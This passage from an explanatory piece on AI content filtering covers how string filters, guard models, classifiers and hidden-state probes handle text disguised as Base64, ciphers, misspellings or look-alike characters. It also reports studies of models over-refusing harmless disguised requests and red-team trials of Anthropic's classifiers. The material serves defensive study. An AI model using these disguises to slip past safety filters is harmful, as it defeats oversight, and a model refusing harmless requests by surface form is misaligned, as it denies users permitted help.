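*Base64Bench* (2025) tested whether models can convert text to and from Base64 without tools or written reasoning. The models had to encode and decode each of 1,700 texts, which included common words, web addresses and random strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9 per cent completely right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7 per cent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 65.8 per cent. Most models were better at decoding than encoding. Several newer Claude models are missing from the results because they refused the task or set off safety filters too often, so we can't infer from their absence whether they could do it.

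The smallest models could decode some common words but failed on random text, as we would expect if they relied on associations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly decoded 58 per cent of random strings of about 130 characters. If its errors were independent, this would require about 99.6 per cent accuracy per character.

The model could not have produced these random strings by guessing or by recalling them from training. The benchmark's author takes this as a sign that the model uses something like the Base64 algorithm. However, a large model might instead have memorised the Base64 forms of many three-character blocks, since letters and digits allow only 62³, or 238,328, of them. A better test would compare blocks that are common in web text with blocks that almost never occur there. If the model were applying the rule, it should do equally well on both.

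### Fluent but wrong

When a model decodes a cipher incorrectly, its answer is often still a fluent sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences with a similar but unlikely one, then encrypted the sentences in rot-13. GPT-4 produced the original word more often than the one that had been encrypted. For example, it decoded "of their owl" as "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" as a plan to collaborate with "others".

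With unfamiliar shifts, GPT-4's answers were much less related to the original. They differed from the correct text by an average of 3.4 characters with a shift of 13 and 68.4 with a shift of 10. In one case, it replaced a sentence about a doctor of humanities with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. With a shift of two, it turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence about decryption and programming languages, apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher.

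Li and colleagues found similar errors in newer models, which replaced words with synonyms, rearranged sentences and got names wrong. To measure how much the models relied on plausibility, they added noise to the 40 most predictable texts before encrypting them. Claude's score fell from 59.2 to 25.1 per cent and o1-mini's from 24.3 to 5.8 per cent. A program that applied the cipher's rule to each character would have done equally well on both versions.

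There is less systematic evidence on puzzles without a known rule. *ALICE* (2025) gives one example in which GPT-5 solved a cryptogram (a short text in a simple substitution cipher) incorrectly and dropped a letter to make its solution fit, and another in which it thought for longer and gave no answer. These examples don't show how often such failures occur.

A model can also decode a text only partly correctly. In a test published by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a model from the French company Mistral received a question in Base64 asking for the year after George Washington's birth. It decoded the question as "What is the base64 encoding of 'hello world'?" The first two words were correct, perhaps because any text that begins with them looks the same at the start in Base64, but the model made up the rest. Anyone who knows the encoding rule can easily check such an answer by encoding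 it again and comparing the result with the original.

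## Why do filters that match strings miss what the model reads?

Suppose the furniture shop doesn't want its chatbot to give gardening advice, so it adds "garden" to its string filter. The filter misses "gadren" and the Base64 form Z2FyZGVu. It also misses a customer's question about "the roses behind my house". That question contains no misspelling or code, so even a filter that could undo every disguise would let it through.

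### Listed words and unwanted questions

Most string filters first rewrite the text in a standard form, for example by changing capitals to small letters. This step is normalisation. If t is the text, N(t) is its normalised form and L is the list, the filter's whole rule is:

block t if N(t) contains at least one pattern from L

The shop wants to block questions with a certain meaning, and the model's answer also depends on meaning. The rule mentions only characters, so it can go wrong in two ways:

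| | Contains "garden" | Doesn't contain "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for gardening advice | "When should I water my garden?" (correctly blocked) | "When should I water the roses behind my house?" (missed) |
| Asks about something else | "Do you sell garden chairs?" (false positive) | "Do you sell desks?" (correctly allowed) |

The number of misses also depends on the model behind the filter. GPT-4 restored fully scrambled sentences much better than GPT-3.5-turbo. If a company switches to a model that is better at reading obfuscated text but keeps the same keyword list, the filter blocks the same prompts as before, but the new model understands more of what gets through.

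Paraphrase probably causes more misses than any disguise, because there are so many ordinary ways to say the same thing. If each of five parts of a question can be worded four ways, the question has 4⁵, or 1,024, versions, all in correct English. The shop could add "roses", "lawn" and "flower bed" to its list, but then it would also turn away people looking for lawn chairs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that people can also express hateful or lewd ideas through innuendo, without a single "bad" word.

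### How many ways are there to misspell "garden"?

In *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig gives a formula for the number of strings that are one simple change away from a word. A word of n letters has n deletions, n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions, for a total of 54n + 25, which is 349 for "garden".

Some of these are duplicates. Six of the replacements put the same letter back. Six of the insertions repeat others, because adding an r before or after the existing r gives "garrden" either way. That leaves 337 distinct misspellings:

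| Change | Example | Distinct results |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one letter | garen | 6 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | gadren | 5 |
| Replace one letter | gatden | 150 |
| Insert one letter | garfden | 176 |

A commercial filter with room for 10,000 entries, such as AWS's, could hold only 29 words like "garden" together with all their single-change variants. Variants with two changes are far more numerous. Replacing exactly two letters of "garden" gives 9,375 strings, which would almost fill the list.

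Look-alike characters multiply the number of possible spellings in the same way. If every letter of "garden" has three forms, the ordinary one and two look-alikes, there are 3⁶, or 729, ways to write the word. With ten letters, "rose garden" could be written in 59,049 ways.

A filter can detect these strings without storing them all. It can calculate whether a word is one change away from "garden", or convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters before it searches. But any rule broad enough to cover the variants may also match unrelated words.

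### What Unicode normalisation and look-alike tables repair

Unicode normalisation is one of the safer repairs. The Unicode standard defines four normalisation forms based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways to store the same character, such as é stored as one code point or as an e followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants such as superscripts, mathematical bold letters and the full-width letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters.

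NFC and NFD handle only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD also handle compatibility equivalence. A filter that applies NFKC therefore converts "garden" in full-width or mathematical bold letters to ordinary letters. But normalisation leaves most characters unchanged, including the Cyrillic а, which looks like the Latin a.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) has a separate procedure for look-alikes. It converts a string into a "skeleton" that other programs can compare but that nobody is meant to read. For ordinary left-to-right text, there are four steps:

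1. Separate accented letters into letters and accents.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its counterpart in a table of look-alikes, if it has one.
4. Separate any accented letters that the replacements introduced.

Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. "Garden" with a Cyrillic а and an invisible character in the middle has the same skeleton as the normal word, so a filter that compares skeletons would catch it. The filter would miss "gârdên" because the accents remain in the skeleton.

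The procedure is designed for identifiers such as domain names and usernames, and its documentation warns that the test may be "overly inclusive". If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the procedure treats all three as alike, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. A related test, which checks whether a string has any look-alike in another script, is likely to flag many legitimate strings because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike.

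Normalisation and the look-alike table sometimes conflict. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the software developer paultendo, gives the example of the long s (ſ) in eighteenth-century printing. NFKC converts it to s, the letter it represents, while the table converts it to f because the two look alike. A filter that used only the table would turn "teſt" into "teft". Applying NFKC first avoids this problem.

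The table also converts a capital I to a small l, so "AI" and the name "Al" have the same skeleton. It lacks some small capitals, too. Of its roughly 6,565 entries, paultendo kept 605 that produce a Latin letter or digit and that NFKC doesn't already handle, then added eight for the missing small capitals.

Neither method changes "gadren", because all its letters are ordinary Latin ones.

### What a wider match costs

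A filter can also remove accents, ignore spaces or tolerate misspellings. Each step makes more strings match a blocked word, including some harmless words.

| Disguise | Repair | Innocent text that the repair can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters | Convert look-alikes | Russian сор ("litter") matches "cop" |
| Invisible characters | Delete them | Persian for "a letter" becomes "names of" |
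| gârdên | Remove accents | Spanish año ("year") becomes ano ("anus") |
| gar den | Remove spaces and punctuation | "too much sugar, dentists warn" contains "garden" |
| gatden | Allow one replaced letter | "warden" and "harden" match "garden" |
| gdearn | Ignore the order of the letters | "danger" matches "garden" |
| the roses behind my house | None | |

The Persian example comes from the Unicode Consortium, which points out that some languages need these invisible characters to write common words correctly.

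Short words cause the most false matches. "Cat" has only 181 variants at one change, but they include "at", "act", "bat", "car", "cart", "chat" and "coat". A filter that allowed one mistake in every three-letter entry would block a lot of ordinary English.

A spelling corrector is more selective. The program in Norvig's *Spelling Corrector in Python 3* (2007) leaves words in its dictionary unchanged. For any other word, it looks for dictionary words one change away, then two, and chooses the most frequent. A filter that ran this program first would probably turn "gadren" into "garden" and leave "warden" and "danger" unchanged. But if the surname Arden weren't in the dictionary, it would probably become "garden" too.

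The corrector also looks at each word by itself, so it would accept "warden" as correctly spelled in "When should I water the roses in my warden?" In terms of the noisy-channel rule, it uses the spelling and how common each word is in general. Unlike a language model, it doesn't use how likely the word is in this sentence.

### Scunthorpe and other false positives

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because its profanity filter found an obscene word in the town's name. Blocking harmless text because of the letters it contains has since been called the Scunthorpe problem.

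Spam filters have failed in the same way. Craig Cockburn, a software specialist in Scotland, reported in 2004 that his job title caused problems with his work email because "specialist" contains "Cialis", the name of a drug often advertised in spam. Hotmail also rejected his surname and at first told him to spell it with a zero instead of the letter o, an obfuscated version that its filter would have accepted.

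Matching only whole words would have prevented these errors, but it doesn't help when a word has more than one meaning. In 2006, a filter blocked a Manchester man's emails to his council about a planning application because he had used the word "erection" for a structure. For a year, Facebook deactivated the page of CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, because Facebook's filters associated the abbreviation CP with child abuse material.

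Filters that match by sound also make mistakes. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name. The letters "wh" usually sound like an f in Māori, so the filter's phonetic analysis matched the beginning of the name to a swear word. The town fixed this by adding its name to a list of exceptions, but such a list only covers mistakes that somebody has already discovered.

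In 2003, British members of Parliament found that a new spam filter was blocking emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were debating. The filter also blocked emails in Welsh because it didn't recognise the language.

These incidents show how string filters fail, but they can't give an error rate because people report absurd mistakes and rarely notice correct decisions.

### Whose text did the C4 word list remove?

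Dodge and colleagues measured the effects of a string filter on a much larger scale, in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages that Google used to train T5. C4's creators discarded every page that contained any word from a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

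The researchers compared C4 with a version made without the word list. Lengths are in words and punctuation marks:

| | Pages | Total length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word list (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The filter removed less than 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, because the removed pages were more than three times as long as the rest on average. Part of the reason may be simple probability. If each word on a page has a small chance q of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that a page of n words contains at least one is:

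chance of removal = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q were 1 in 10,000, the filter would remove about 4 per cent of pages with 400 words and 13 per cent of pages with 1,400. A long medical article or court judgment is therefore more likely to be removed than a short advertisement, even if it is no more offensive. The same applies to chatbots when a user pastes in a long document.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the filter had removed and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. This suggests many false positives, although some of the other 69 per cent may have been hateful or toxic text, which the filter was also meant to remove.

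The researchers then looked at which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. Words for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were more strongly associated with removal than words for racial and ethnic identities. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded pages and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, and most of its pages were the kind the filter was meant to remove, but these error rates are still high.

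The differences between varieties of English were even larger. Another program estimated which variety each page was written in:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The filter was almost seven times as likely to remove pages in African American English as pages in White-aligned English. Pages in African American English were already rare, and after filtering they made up only 0.07 per cent of C4. One cause may be that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it. Dodge and colleagues mention a reclaimed slur that people consider less offensive when a Black speaker says it, but a word list can't take the speaker into account.

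The exact removal rates are less certain than the difference between them. The program that identified the varieties was trained on tweets and US census data, so it may have misclassified some web pages, for example by mistaking informal writing for a particular dialect. The researchers also didn't measure how much offensive text the filter missed. Still, the evidence of unequal removal is strong enough to support their advice against using word lists to clean training data from the web.

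A prompt filter applies the same rule, but it rejects a person's request instead of discarding a web page. We would expect a prompt filter that used the C4 list to make similar mistakes, though probably at different rates because prompts are usually much shorter than web pages.

### China's keyword libraries

Despite these problems, China's standard for public AI services explicitly calls for keyword lists. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

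The standard describes a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library must cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight of them, including incitement to subvert state power and the promotion of violence or pornography, need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination, such as gender or age discrimination, and need at least 100 each. These minimums total 2,500, so providers can choose how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

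These numbers are less binding than they may sound, because they appear in an appendix marked "for reference" and an online index entry, *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, classifies the whole document as a recommended standard. CSET also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Still, companies have a practical reason to follow the standard, since one of its stated purposes is to support the registration of AI services.

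The standard requires other checks besides keywords. Its main text requires providers to check what users type using "keywords, classification models, and other means", and to set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. Providers must also filter all training data, using methods such as keywords, classification models and manual checks. The classification models should cover all 31 risks in the standard, but the keyword library has to cover only 17. The remaining risks include defamation, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property, which would be hard to detect with a word list.

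Assessors also test the system directly:

| What they check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords, classifiers or similar means | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
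| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test checks whether the model is too cautious. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, gender and health, where an innocent question may well contain a sensitive word. A model that refused every question containing such a word would fail. But the test measures only the model's own refusals, so a good result would not show that the keyword filter in front of it also lets innocent questions through.

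### Where string filters work well

String filters are fast because a program can combine thousands of entries into a single search structure and look for all of them in one pass through the text. The search time depends mainly on the length of the text. This makes string filters practical on a phone, where running a second model might be too slow. The Chinese standard names keyword libraries as a way to check the output of models that run on a user's own device.

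They are also predictable and easy to audit. The same text always produces the same result. If a filter wrongly blocks the name of a town, its operator can see which entry caused the block, remove it and test the filter again within minutes. A trained classifier's mistakes can be harder to trace. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's filter thoroughly because the list was public and the rule was simple enough to switch off.

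String filters are most useful when the exact characters matter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* itself uses string matching to check whether C4 contained questions and answers from tests of language models, which would let a model score well from memory. It found 53.6 per cent of the sentences from one test based on Wikipedia in C4, ignoring only capitals and punctuation. This figure leaves out reworded copies, but a long passage that matches word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

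String matching also works well on web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection of web text in which adult pages are identified by their address instead of their vocabulary, using a list of about 3.7 million addresses and domains. People and automated programs add to the list, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. A medical page doesn't get on such a list just because it names a part of the body. The method can still miss new sites, and listing an entire social network would also flag its harmless pages.

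Exact matching works best for passwords, account numbers and access keys. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible 12-character passwords of letters and digits, so a randomly generated one will almost never appear in innocent text. A small change also usually makes a password useless, whereas a reader still understands "gadren" as "garden". A filter that checks a model's replies for known passwords can therefore catch exact copies with almost no false positives. It would still miss a password that the model wrote with a space after every character, and a person could easily remove the spaces and use it.

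## Can a filter that reads meaning do better?

The furniture shop could replace its word list with a classifier filter, also called a guard model, which is trained to judge whether a prompt asks for gardening advice. It could block the question about "the roses behind my house" and let through the one about garden chairs. But it would first have to recognize that "gadren" and Z2FyZGVu mean "garden", as the chatbot does. To help with this, it could use a decoder, signs that a text is encoded, the chatbot's answer or the chatbot's hidden states.

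### Decoding the text first

A filter can undo a disguise before it checks the text. Unicode normalisation does this for some variant characters, and a decoder can do it for Base64, Morse code or a shift cipher. The decoder looks for text that fits a known format, decodes it and passes both the original and decoded versions to the next check.

Recognising how text was encoded can be harder than decoding it. The word "rose" is valid Base64, because all four letters belong to the Base64 alphabet. It decodes to three bytes that don't form readable text, so the decoder can discard the result. Text in a shift cipher doesn't include the shift that was used, so the decoder has to try all 25.

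Every extra version a filter checks adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand and checks all 25 shifted versions as well as the original. If its errors are independent, the chance of a false positive rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 − 0.999²⁶, or about 2.6 per cent. Discarding versions that don't resemble English should remove most of this increase, because usually only one of the 26 makes sense.

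A decoder also covers only the rules that its developers thought of. They could use a language model to restore the text instead, but the model might change the meaning, and the filter would then classify a fluent sentence that the user didn't intend.

### Counting characters per token

A cheaper method detects encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the tokeniser as the detector. Encoded text contains few of the common strings that have long tokens, so it breaks into shorter pieces:

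characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, when every letter is shifted three places in the alphabet. The filter flags any text below 2.92 characters per token, the threshold for this tokeniser. This check adds almost no computation, because the chatbot has to tokenise the text anyway.

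The researchers tested the method on nearly 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections. They also disguised each prompt in five ways: Base64, binary digits, shifting letters three places in the alphabet, reversing the text, and replacing some letters with digits. With the best threshold for each of four tokenisers, the filter classified 99.7 to 99.9 per cent of all the texts correctly. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can also find an encoded part of a prompt by sliding a small window along it.

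Five-sixths of these texts were disguised, so false positives have little effect on the overall accuracy. They are easier to see in the separate results for each disguise. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6 per cent for four of the five disguises, each compared with an equal number of ordinary prompts. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught nearly all the disguised texts and made the same mistakes on ordinary prompts each time. If so, it wrongly flagged about 0.8 per cent of ordinary prompts. The same reasoning gives about 0.4 per cent for Llama 3.2's tokeniser and 1.2 per cent for Gemma 3's.

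Source code, web addresses and part numbers could produce more false positives, because they often contain strings that a tokeniser cuts into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test source code. Chinese and Arabic prompts also have few characters per token, so they look like encoded English. To tell them apart, the researchers added GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits a Chinese character into several tokens. Each token produces at least one character when decoded separately, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original text. In English, the two lengths are equal. Comparing the lengths identifies the script, but the researchers did not examine disguised text in Chinese or Arabic.

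The method also misses light damage. "When should I water the roses in my garden?" has 43 characters and probably ten tokens, or 4.3 characters per token. If misspelling "garden" as "gadren" turns one token into three, the figure falls only to 3.6. A low figure is also a better reason to check a prompt more closely than to reject it, because harmless text such as a student's homework on Base64 would have one too.

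### Why a guard model may misread a prompt

Many guard models are small language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. They check every prompt, so they have to be fast and cheap to run. This can leave them unable to read a prompt that the larger chatbot understands.

A guard may have its own tokeniser, which can split "gadren" into different pieces that may be harder to rebuild into a word. Its training data may contain few misspelled or encoded requests, especially in languages other than English. It may also be far smaller than the model it protects, and small models usually cope worse with heavily damaged text. Some guards answer with a single token, so they can't write out the letters of a cipher as they decode it.

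Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own guard with 14 others on Russian requests. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology, and tested them in their original form and after eight kinds of change, including random capitals, the wrong keyboard layout and informal rewording. The table shows results for six of the guards.

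| Guard (billions of parameters) | Original: harmless flagged | Original: harmful missed | Changed: harmless flagged | Changed: harmful missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (0.6) | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (4) | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% | 97 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% | 153 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% | 86 ms |
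| OpenGuardrails (15) | 1% | 32% | 3% | 40% | 63 ms |

Within the Qwen3Guard family, larger models missed fewer harmful requests. But OpenGuardrails, the largest model in the table, missed three times as many changed requests as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which its developers had trained on Russian text with similar changes. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests after the changes than before, but it also flagged 24 per cent of the harmless ones. We would expect both results from a guard that treats strange text as suspicious in itself.

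The table exaggerates the rise in false positives, because most of the original harmless requests had no changed version. For the 450 that did, HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of the originals and 13.9 per cent of the changed versions.

Training on disguised examples helps only if they resemble the ones the guard will receive. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5 per cent of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Its training examples had replaced a few characters differently from the test. After the developers corrected this and changed the mix of examples, the guard missed 12.5 per cent, but it still flagged 26.2 per cent of harmless requests typed the same way. Over six rounds of added training data, lowering one error rate repeatedly raised the other. The developers wrote this test and used it while improving their guard, so the guard's lead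 over other guards is less certain than this trade-off.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. They scored each guard by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags). The scores ranged from 39.9 per cent for the first Llama Guard to 91.2 per cent for the larger version of PolyGuard. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

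The researchers also asked the guards to quote the words that justified their verdicts. Even the best, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored only 11.7 per cent for quoting the correct words from prompts. A guard may therefore be little help to an operator who wants to know why it blocked a harmless prompt, whereas a string filter can report which entry matched.

### When almost every prompt is harmless

In *TRACE*, 57 per cent of the prompts were unsafe. A public chatbot receives a far smaller share, and this greatly changes what a flag means. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are disguised harmful requests, and that a filter detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It correctly flags 99 prompts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of 999,900, or about 5,000. Its precision is:

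precision = 99 / (99 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9 per cent

About 98 of every 100 flagged prompts are therefore harmless, although the filter makes the right decision on 99.5 per cent of all prompts. Precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

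The first row uses the estimated rate for characters per token with GPT-4o's tokeniser. In a million prompts, raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent would catch only one more harmful prompt, while halving a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would avoid flagging about 2,500 harmless ones.

A cascade adds a second filter that checks only the prompts the first one flags. This saves computing because the second filter processes few prompts. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, it leaves 98 correct flags and 25 false ones, which raises precision from 1.9 to about 80 per cent. Real filters often make similar mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

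### Checking the answer as well as the question

A filter on the chatbot's output can work without decoding the prompt. If a customer asks in Base64 about roses and the chatbot replies "Water them early in the morning", the filter can recognise the reply as gardening advice.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that combines a filter for prompts with a filter for answers. It targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted, such as explanations of school chemistry, and what is restricted. A language model writes examples for each rule, and the developers then translate, reword and otherwise transform them so that the training data contains the same meaning in many forms. The answer filter updates its score at every token,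 so it can stop an answer halfway through.

With these filters, the chatbot refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to obtain restricted information in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent without them. The filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and increased computing by 23.7 per cent. In a separate trial, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. That trial used an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the system with the 0.38-point increase.

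An answer can be hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the answer in its context. They then built a cascade, and finally made its first stage a probe on the chatbot's hidden states. The table shows how much computation each system adds, as a percentage of what the original system adds.

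| System | Added computing | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold saving in computing, but that is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. The saving over the separate filters is about 29-fold, which is still very large. Anthropic also compares the final system's flag rate of 0.05 per cent with the earlier figure of 0.38 per cent, but the paper's own version of the separate filters flagged only 0.073 per cent, so the improvement over them is much smaller.

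The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. At the rate found for the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four serious weaknesses, and at the rate for the cascade of two classifiers, about two. The attempts on the final system revealed only one. This is encouraging, but chance could explain much of the difference, and the test questions and rewards also changed between trials.

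### Reading the chatbot's hidden states

The probe in Anthropic's final system works like the probes that find letters in embeddings. It multiplies the numbers in the chatbot's hidden states by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. The chatbot has already computed those hidden states, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion calculations per token.

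A probe also avoids some of the mismatch between a guard and the model it protects, because it uses that model's own hidden states. If the chatbot rebuilds "garden" from the pieces of "gadren", the result is in those states. The probe may still miss it, because a decoded request may not produce the same hidden states as the same request in plain English.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one unusual token would not trigger a false alarm. They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain restricted information, with a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The two made somewhat different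 mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic. The 0.05 per cent includes any correct flags, so it is not exactly a false-positive rate.

Google DeepMind uses a similar method to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a second copy of the model instructed to judge each prompt. The best probes performed about as well at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 per cent to the full model, the error rate was lower than with either alone, although the margins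 of error were wide. In preliminary experiments in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes also judged prompts better than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku did.

Long prompts caused problems for the older designs. If ten harmful tokens each score 1 and every other token scores 0, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over a short stretch of text. But their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

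Only someone with access to a model's internals can install a probe. A furniture shop that pays to use a commercial chatbot would have to rely on the provider to install one, but it could still run its own guard on prompts and answers.

### Does safety training have the same weakness?

As a further defence, developers usually train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. This training could teach a model to respond to meaning, but the model may also learn to associate certain words or formats with requests it should refuse.

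Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2024 to measure refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The test has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which uses it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea to 580 prompts and marks the words in each that might cause a refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that more than a few alarming words may cause models to refuse harmless requests. The researchers took harmful requests from training data, removed only the explicitly harmful words, and called the remaining wording a "refusal trigger". For example, a model that learns to refuse "Give me step-by-step instructions for" followed by something dangerous might come to associate those opening words with refusal. Harmless requests that the models refused had hidden states closer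 to those of the triggers than harmless requests they accepted. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the models had partly learned to refuse a style of request.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format directly. They gave four open models with seven or eight billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The models received each request in plain text, and again in look-alike letters inside instructions describing it as encoded. They could decode 88 to 98 per cent of the encoded versions. The table shows how many requests the models refused.

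| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alikes, harmful | Look-alikes, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On disguised text, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. A test that used only harmful requests would rate it the safest of the four models. Qwen still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well.

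Zhang and colleagues also kept the instructions about encoding but left the requests in ordinary letters. Llama refused 83 per cent of the harmless requests, so the instructions caused most of its extra refusals. Qwen refused only 12 per cent, so most of its extra refusals came from the look-alike letters. Results also depended on the disguise. With mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 41 per cent of harmless requests and Qwen 9 per cent. Mistral refused every request in that form, but it could not read the letters.

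Training can improve this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through three stages of safety and instruction training and measured the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. In plain text, the gap grew from 55 to 80 percentage points. With look-alike letters, it grew by almost the same amount, from 20 to 46 points, but was still about 34 points smaller than in plain text. These are small models, and the results may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

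Safety training can therefore make mistakes similar to a keyword filter's, although it is much more flexible. It can also err in the opposite direction, because a model may not refuse harmful requests in every form of text it can read.

### What no filter can guarantee

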